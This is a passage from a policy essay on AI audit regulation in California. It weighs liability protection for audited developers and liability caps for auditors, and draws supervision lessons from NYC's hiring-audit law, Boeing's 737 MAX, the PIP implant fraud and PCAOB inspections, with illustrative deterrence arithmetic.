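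One good argument for giving some legal protection to developers that pass an audit is that it could encourage participation when audits are voluntary. Commissioning an audit is risky because the report may list faults that an injured person's lawyer can later use in court, and a developer can avoid creating such a list by never looking for faults. Protection could make up for that risk.

Protection from liability is worth most to careless developers, because they have the most to avoid. Suppose a careless developer expects to pay $20 million a year in claims. It could reduce this to $2 million by spending $10 million on safety. Without an audit or any protection, being careful costs $12 million in total, compared with $20 million for being careless, so the developer has a reason to be careful.

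Now suppose that a $1 million audit removes all liability for developers that pass, and that careful developers pass 95% of the time. Being careful then costs $11.1 million on average (10 + 1 + 0.05 × 2). The cost of being careless depends on how often careless developers pass. The table also includes weaker protection that halves claims against developers that pass. All the figures are illustrative.

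| Chance that a careless developer passes | Careless, full protection | Careless, half protection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $17 million | $19 million |
| 50% | $11 million | $16 million |
| 80% | $5 million | $13 million |
| Average cost of being careful | $11.1 million | $12.1 million |

With full protection, carelessness costs a developer less than care once careless developers pass the audit about half the time, but with half protection they must pass about 90% of the time. Strong protection therefore requires audits that catch most careless developers, and short audits that rely on the company's own statements may not catch enough of them. California was probably right to drop the early version, at least until someone has measured how often its auditors miss serious faults.

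The final wording may be too weak to attract many developers, though. Mondaq notes that its exact meaning is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Developers therefore can't easily estimate how much an audit would protect them. California could offer more definite protection without restoring the broad defence. It could give a developer a limited presumption of reasonable care, covering the risks and model versions the auditor examined, until the audit expired. A developer that withheld evidence or failed to fix a reported fault would lose the presumption.

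Protection from liability would be worth very little to audited developers if courts decided that developers seldom have to pay for harm their agents cause. The SAFE AI Act would increase developers' liability, so it would also make any such protection more valuable.

### When the auditor is at fault

A developer that passes an audit may still cause harm, and its victims may want to sue the auditor too. AB 1405 provides for removal from the register and referral to the authorities, but not for compensation. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which has often protected auditors from people who weren't their clients. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue a company's accountants for negligence, although it allowed a claim for fraud. The judges worried that accountants could otherwise owe unlimited sums to unlimited numbers of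 people.

An auditor that earns $6 million from an AI audit can't pay for a $10 billion catastrophe, and even METR's recent funding commitments would cover less than 1% of it. If auditors were liable for all the damage, cautious ones would leave the market, and those that stayed might be the ones with the least to lose. But an auditor with no liability has less reason to spend two more weeks on a difficult test.

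A cap on liability could keep some of the incentive. If negligent auditors had to pay up to ten times their fee, the auditor paid $6 million could lose at most $60 million, which it might be able to insure against. The cap shouldn't apply to an auditor who knowingly signed a false report. A court would also need a fair test of negligence, such as whether a competent auditor with the same access would have found the fault. The limitations section that AB 1405 requires would help. If the auditor stated there that the developer had withheld certain logs, it wouldn't be to blame for missing what was in them.

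Some evaluators need protection from developers. A researcher who tests a public model without permission may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close the researcher's account or sue. A legal safe harbour would forbid both if the researcher acted in good faith and reported any dangerous flaw privately first. California's two laws don't include one, though AB 1405 does protect audit firm employees who report their firm's violations to the state. The November report also recommends extending whistleblower protection at AI companies to contractors and former employees, which might help some evaluators who work inside a developer.

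A safe harbour shouldn't cover tests that affect outsiders, as some of AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 did. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. An evaluator who lets a model attack outsiders should also be liable to them, even if the test was otherwise careful and the developer agreed to it.

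## Supervising auditors with a small government staff

California's register will list who may audit an AI company, but it won't protect anyone from a registered auditor's poor work unless officials can recognise it. Officials can't repeat every audit without hiring as many specialists as the auditors have. How much officials need to know depends on how audits go wrong, which has varied widely in other fields.

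### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Under the law, employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and sex bias every year, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

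For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audits by 391 employers and found only 18, along with 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or outweigh every other factor, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its managers' opinions count for more than the software's score.

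The audits that did exist were hard to find and often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them, because the city kept no central collection and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one. Some auditors had tested tools on randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats real applicants. One auditor "passed" tools even when it lacked race or sex data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

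The city's consumer and worker protection department was supposed to enforce the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

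Many of these concerned things a careful generalist could check with a list, such as whether the auditor was independent and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it. It had also arranged to get technical help from the city's technology office but seldom asked for any, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The department failed mainly because it didn't use the help it had, though it was also short of expertise.

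Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department blamed limited resources and fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive checks, though their firm sells these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers. Both could be right if officials may search public websites but can't make an employer hand over its records.

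An AI regulator could avoid much of this trouble by using criteria it can check itself, such as revenue, to decide who needs an audit, and by requiring auditors to file every report with it. California's AB 1405 leaves the reports with the auditor and the developer, so state officials may struggle to find bad audits too.

### Boeing and delegated certification

Even a regulator with far more technical expertise can miss a fatal fault if it learns about the product mainly from the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to a unit inside Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 people.

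The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and it could act on a reading from a single sensor, even if that sensor was faulty. The FAA officials who needed to understand the change didn't fully understand it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

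The employees who checked designs for the FAA were also under pressure from Boeing. A House committee that investigated the crashes cited a 2016 company survey in which 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing employed the people doing the checks, so in ISO/IEC's terms this was first-party assessment with a government's authority behind it, not a third-party audit. The closest equivalent in AI would be a regulator that let OpenAI's safety team certify OpenAI's models. The crashes are therefore weak evidence about whether independent auditors can be trusted, but they do show what a government needs to know before it delegates work to anyone. The FAA needed someone to recognise that a minor system had become a dangerous one and take back the job of checking it. In 2020 Congress restricted the FAA's power to delegate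 work on new or critical design features before its own staff have reviewed them.

### A certified maker of breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had a genuine third-party auditor, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited the firm eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the silicone and the paperwork.

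The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received them. PIP's founder later went to prison.

An auditor could have uncovered this without knowing any chemistry. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of silicone in each would need 30 tonnes of the approved material, so invoices for only 10 tonnes would show that it was using something else. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the rules at the time didn't generally require a certifier to do so, or to make surprise visits, unless it had signs that something was wrong. French courts still found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU rules now require certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit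 at least once every five years.

An official supervising TÜV Rheinland could have asked what it had seen that PIP couldn't have staged for a visitor. An AI regulator can ask its auditors the same question about a developer. A developer can prepare a demonstration of its filters, but would find it much harder to make its contracts, electricity bills and server logs all agree with a false story.

### The accounting oversight board

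Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It is a private non-profit controlled by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and funded mostly by fees on public companies and brokers. It had 864 staff in December 2025 and expected to have 817 a year later, on a budget of $362.1 million, according to PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The board has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

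About three-quarters of the 2026 budget, or $272.9 million, pays for staff, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. That is roughly $325,000 per employee, close to the $350,000 assumed in the earlier staffing calculation.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one of these annual inspections. Inspectors chose 64 of Deloitte's audits, 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study current concerns, such as audit work sent to offshore centres. The inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the hardest part.

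They also work mostly from the auditor's files, without direct access to the audited company's books, so they can tell that an auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion but often can't tell whether the company's accounts were wrong. In one of the three audits with serious deficiencies, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue. An inspector has to know what a competent audit would include to notice this, but doesn't have to redo the audit. An official could similarly notice that an AI auditor had vouched for a developer's filters without getting a full list of the routes to the developer's models.

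The table shows the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the six largest firms, using figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| Inspection year | Big Four | BDO | Grant Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 86% | 54% |
| 2024 | 20% | 60% | 48% |
| 2025 | 8% | 34% | 33% |

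These rates exaggerate how common bad audits are, because inspectors choose audits they think are likely to have problems. The fall is still consistent with the idea that publishing each firm's results pushed it to improve, and EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so the improvement looks less impressive over a longer period.

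The latest fall may also reflect weaker supervision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the chance of so large a drop from random variation alone at about 1 in 14,000. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the board or the SEC removed any. The post acknowledges that this explanation is speculative.

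A larger random sample, chosen the same way every year and reported separately, would help settle such questions. In 2025, inspectors picked 12 Deloitte audits at random and found no serious deficiencies. But if 20% of the firm's audits were seriously deficient, a random sample of 12 would still include none of them about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07).

Supervision has led to less improvement among auditors of brokerage firms, for whom the board is still trying to set up a permanent inspection programme. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before.

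An AI supervisor wouldn't need 800 people. The PCAOB inspected 312 audits at the six largest firms alone in 2025. Six frontier developers with two audits each would produce only 12 a year. A few officials could read every audit file and repeat the tests, which is the expensive part, for only a sample.

### The 2012 recommendations

In December 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, adopted recommendations on using third parties to check whether companies comply with regulations. It recognised that these programmes can extend an agency's reach, but also that overseeing them takes resources. Under the recommendations, an agency should first compare a third-party programme with doing the inspections itself, considering the risks and whether it has the resources to supervise the assessors. If it chooses the programme,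 it should set rules on competence and conflicts of interest, monitor assessors' performance, and act against those who perform badly.

New York's department would have benefited from this advice, since it started enforcing Local Law 144 without a working complaints system. But the recommendations are not binding, and they don't specify how many audits an agency should check or how large a penalty it should impose.

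### A working method for AI auditors

Accreditation should include a practical examination. The supervisor could give each applicant a model with faults known to officials and company records containing a few false entries, then see what the applicant finds. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. A firm could then qualify to audit cybersecurity without having to prove that it understands biological weapons.

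Officials should read every audit report and the evidence behind it, and repeat part of a few audits. Like the PCAOB, they should pick some of these back-checks at random and others because something looks odd. They should choose only after the auditor has filed its report, so that the auditor can't save its best work for the audits that will be checked. Officials can retest exactly what the auditor tested if the developer keeps a copy of the model and its filters, so they don't have to return within weeks, as Gujarat's back-checkers did when they retested plants. The law should require developers to keep these copies for at least a year.

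Officials should also compare auditors with one another. Suppose one firm finds serious faults in 2 of 20 examinations and another in 8 of 20. If both were equally strict and had similar clients, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time, so officials would have good reason to review the first firm's files but not to punish it. These comparisons will be slow, because five firms sharing 48 examinations a year (12 audits, each covering four threats) would need about two years to do 20 each. They are also fairer if the supervisor assigns auditors at random, because otherwise the firm that finds fewer faults may have safer clients.

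Incident reports are valuable because they don't depend on the auditor's judgement. The ruptured implants exposed PIP after its certifier had visited eight times without finding the problem. Whenever an AI developer reports a serious incident, the supervisor should find out whether a recent audit covered that part of the company and, if so, why the audit didn't find the problem. The fault may have appeared after the audit, but if an auditor has missed three faults that were already there, officials should repeat more of its work.

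People inside the developer or the audit firm may know about a lenient audit report long before it leads to an incident. They need a confidential channel to the supervisor and protection from dismissal. Financial rewards can also encourage them to report. The SEC pays informants between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Officials can make a few test calls in an afternoon to check that the channel works.

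Finally, the supervisor has to be able to take away an auditor's accreditation. It also needs smaller penalties, since officials will hesitate to close a firm when so few are qualified. It could bar the lead auditor who signed a false report, make the firm pay for a new audit by someone else, or withdraw the firm's endorsement for one speciality. The PCAOB uses publicity in a similar way, keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishing them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then.

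### How many back-checks deter a lenient report?

Let *G* be what an auditor gains from a lenient report, *p* the chance that the supervisor detects it, and *F* the penalty. For an auditor who cares only about money, the lenient report pays only if

*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose an auditor makes a 20% profit on a contract worth $6 million a year. If it writes a lenient report, it keeps the contract for another three years, making $3.6 million in profit, and saves $400,000 by skipping some tests. Its total gain is $4 million. These figures are illustrative.

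If the only penalty is repaying one year's fee of $6 million, the supervisor has to detect at least two-thirds of lenient reports to deter the auditor. But experts can disagree about the evidence, so officials who back-check a report thoroughly might recognise a lenient finding only 60% of the time. In that case the penalty would be too small even if they checked every report.

If the auditor would also lose its licence, and with it three years' profit from four other clients, the penalty rises to about $20 million and a 20% chance of detection is enough. Officials would then have to check the findings of a third of the examinations (0.20/0.60), or 16 of the 48 each year. At three person-years for each thorough check, this would take 48 specialists, compared with nine in the earlier staffing calculation.

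Tips and incident reports reduce the number. If they expose 10% of lenient findings on their own, and officials check a share *b* of all findings with a chance *d* of recognising a lenient one, then

*p* = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *b* × *d*)

Quicker checks help even more. Officials might read the auditor's files closely and repeat only the most important tests, perhaps using a quarter of the effort and having a 40% chance of recognising a lenient finding.

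| Method | Checks needed each year | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough checks only | 16 | 48 |
| Thorough checks, with tips | 9 | 27 |
| Quick checks, with tips | 14 | 10 or 11 |

The staffing calculation allowed for three thorough checks a year. On their own, these would detect a lenient finding less than 4% of the time (3/48 × 0.6), so the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. The same nine specialists could instead do 12 quick checks, and with tips a penalty of about $21 million would be enough. Many quick checks are therefore better than a few thorough ones for keeping auditors honest, at least if a quick check catches 40% of lenient findings. The supervisor can test that rate by including reports with known faults among those its staff review.

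The threat of losing a licence also has to be believable. If auditors think the government would carry it out only half the time, the supervisor has to detect about twice as many lenient reports to deter them equally well. Officials should reserve severe penalties for auditors whose files show that they skipped a required test or ignored evidence. If officials punished every auditor whose conclusion they disagreed with, honest auditors would avoid difficult cases.

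Extra checks can't deter an auditor who stands to gain more from a lenient report than the penalty would take away. Suppose a developer also offers the auditor's parent company $200 million of consulting work, at the same 20% profit. The gain is then at least $40 million, twice the penalty, so the lenient report pays even if the auditor is certain to be caught. Banning auditors from doing other business with the companies they audit would address this problem directly and cost the government very little.

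The same reasoning explains why so few employers had a strong financial reason to comply with Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that yearly maximum, its expected penalty would be $5,475, which could easily be less than the price of an audit. Publishing an unfavourable audit might also attract a discrimination lawsuit costing far more than the fine.

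### The skills that government has to keep

Generalists can do much of the work of supervising auditors. They can check that an auditor is independent, compare invoices with output, test a hotline and notice when a report lists no limitations.

The government also needs a few people who could run an audit themselves. Without them, nobody would know which parts of a file to read closely, or notice that an auditor had used weak tools that made a dangerous model look harmless. These people would lose their skills if they only read other people's reports. Stein and colleagues want government AI institutes to build expertise by doing some audits themselves. Even one or two a year would give officials recent experience of working with a developer's internal records.

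The government also needs its own statisticians to design samples and compare auditors, investigators who know how people falsify records, and lawyers who can defend a decision to revoke a licence in court. Some of these staff need security clearance, or a developer could refuse to show them the evidence behind a disputed finding. The supervisor can hire specialists, such as virologists, for a few days at a time, as long as they don't also work for the developer or its auditor.

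Experts are of little use if officials can ignore them. New York's department could consult a technology office but rarely did, and the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. Both would be less likely if officials had to get an opinion from one of the agency's specialists before closing a technical case. A manager who rejected that opinion would have to send written reasons to the legislature.
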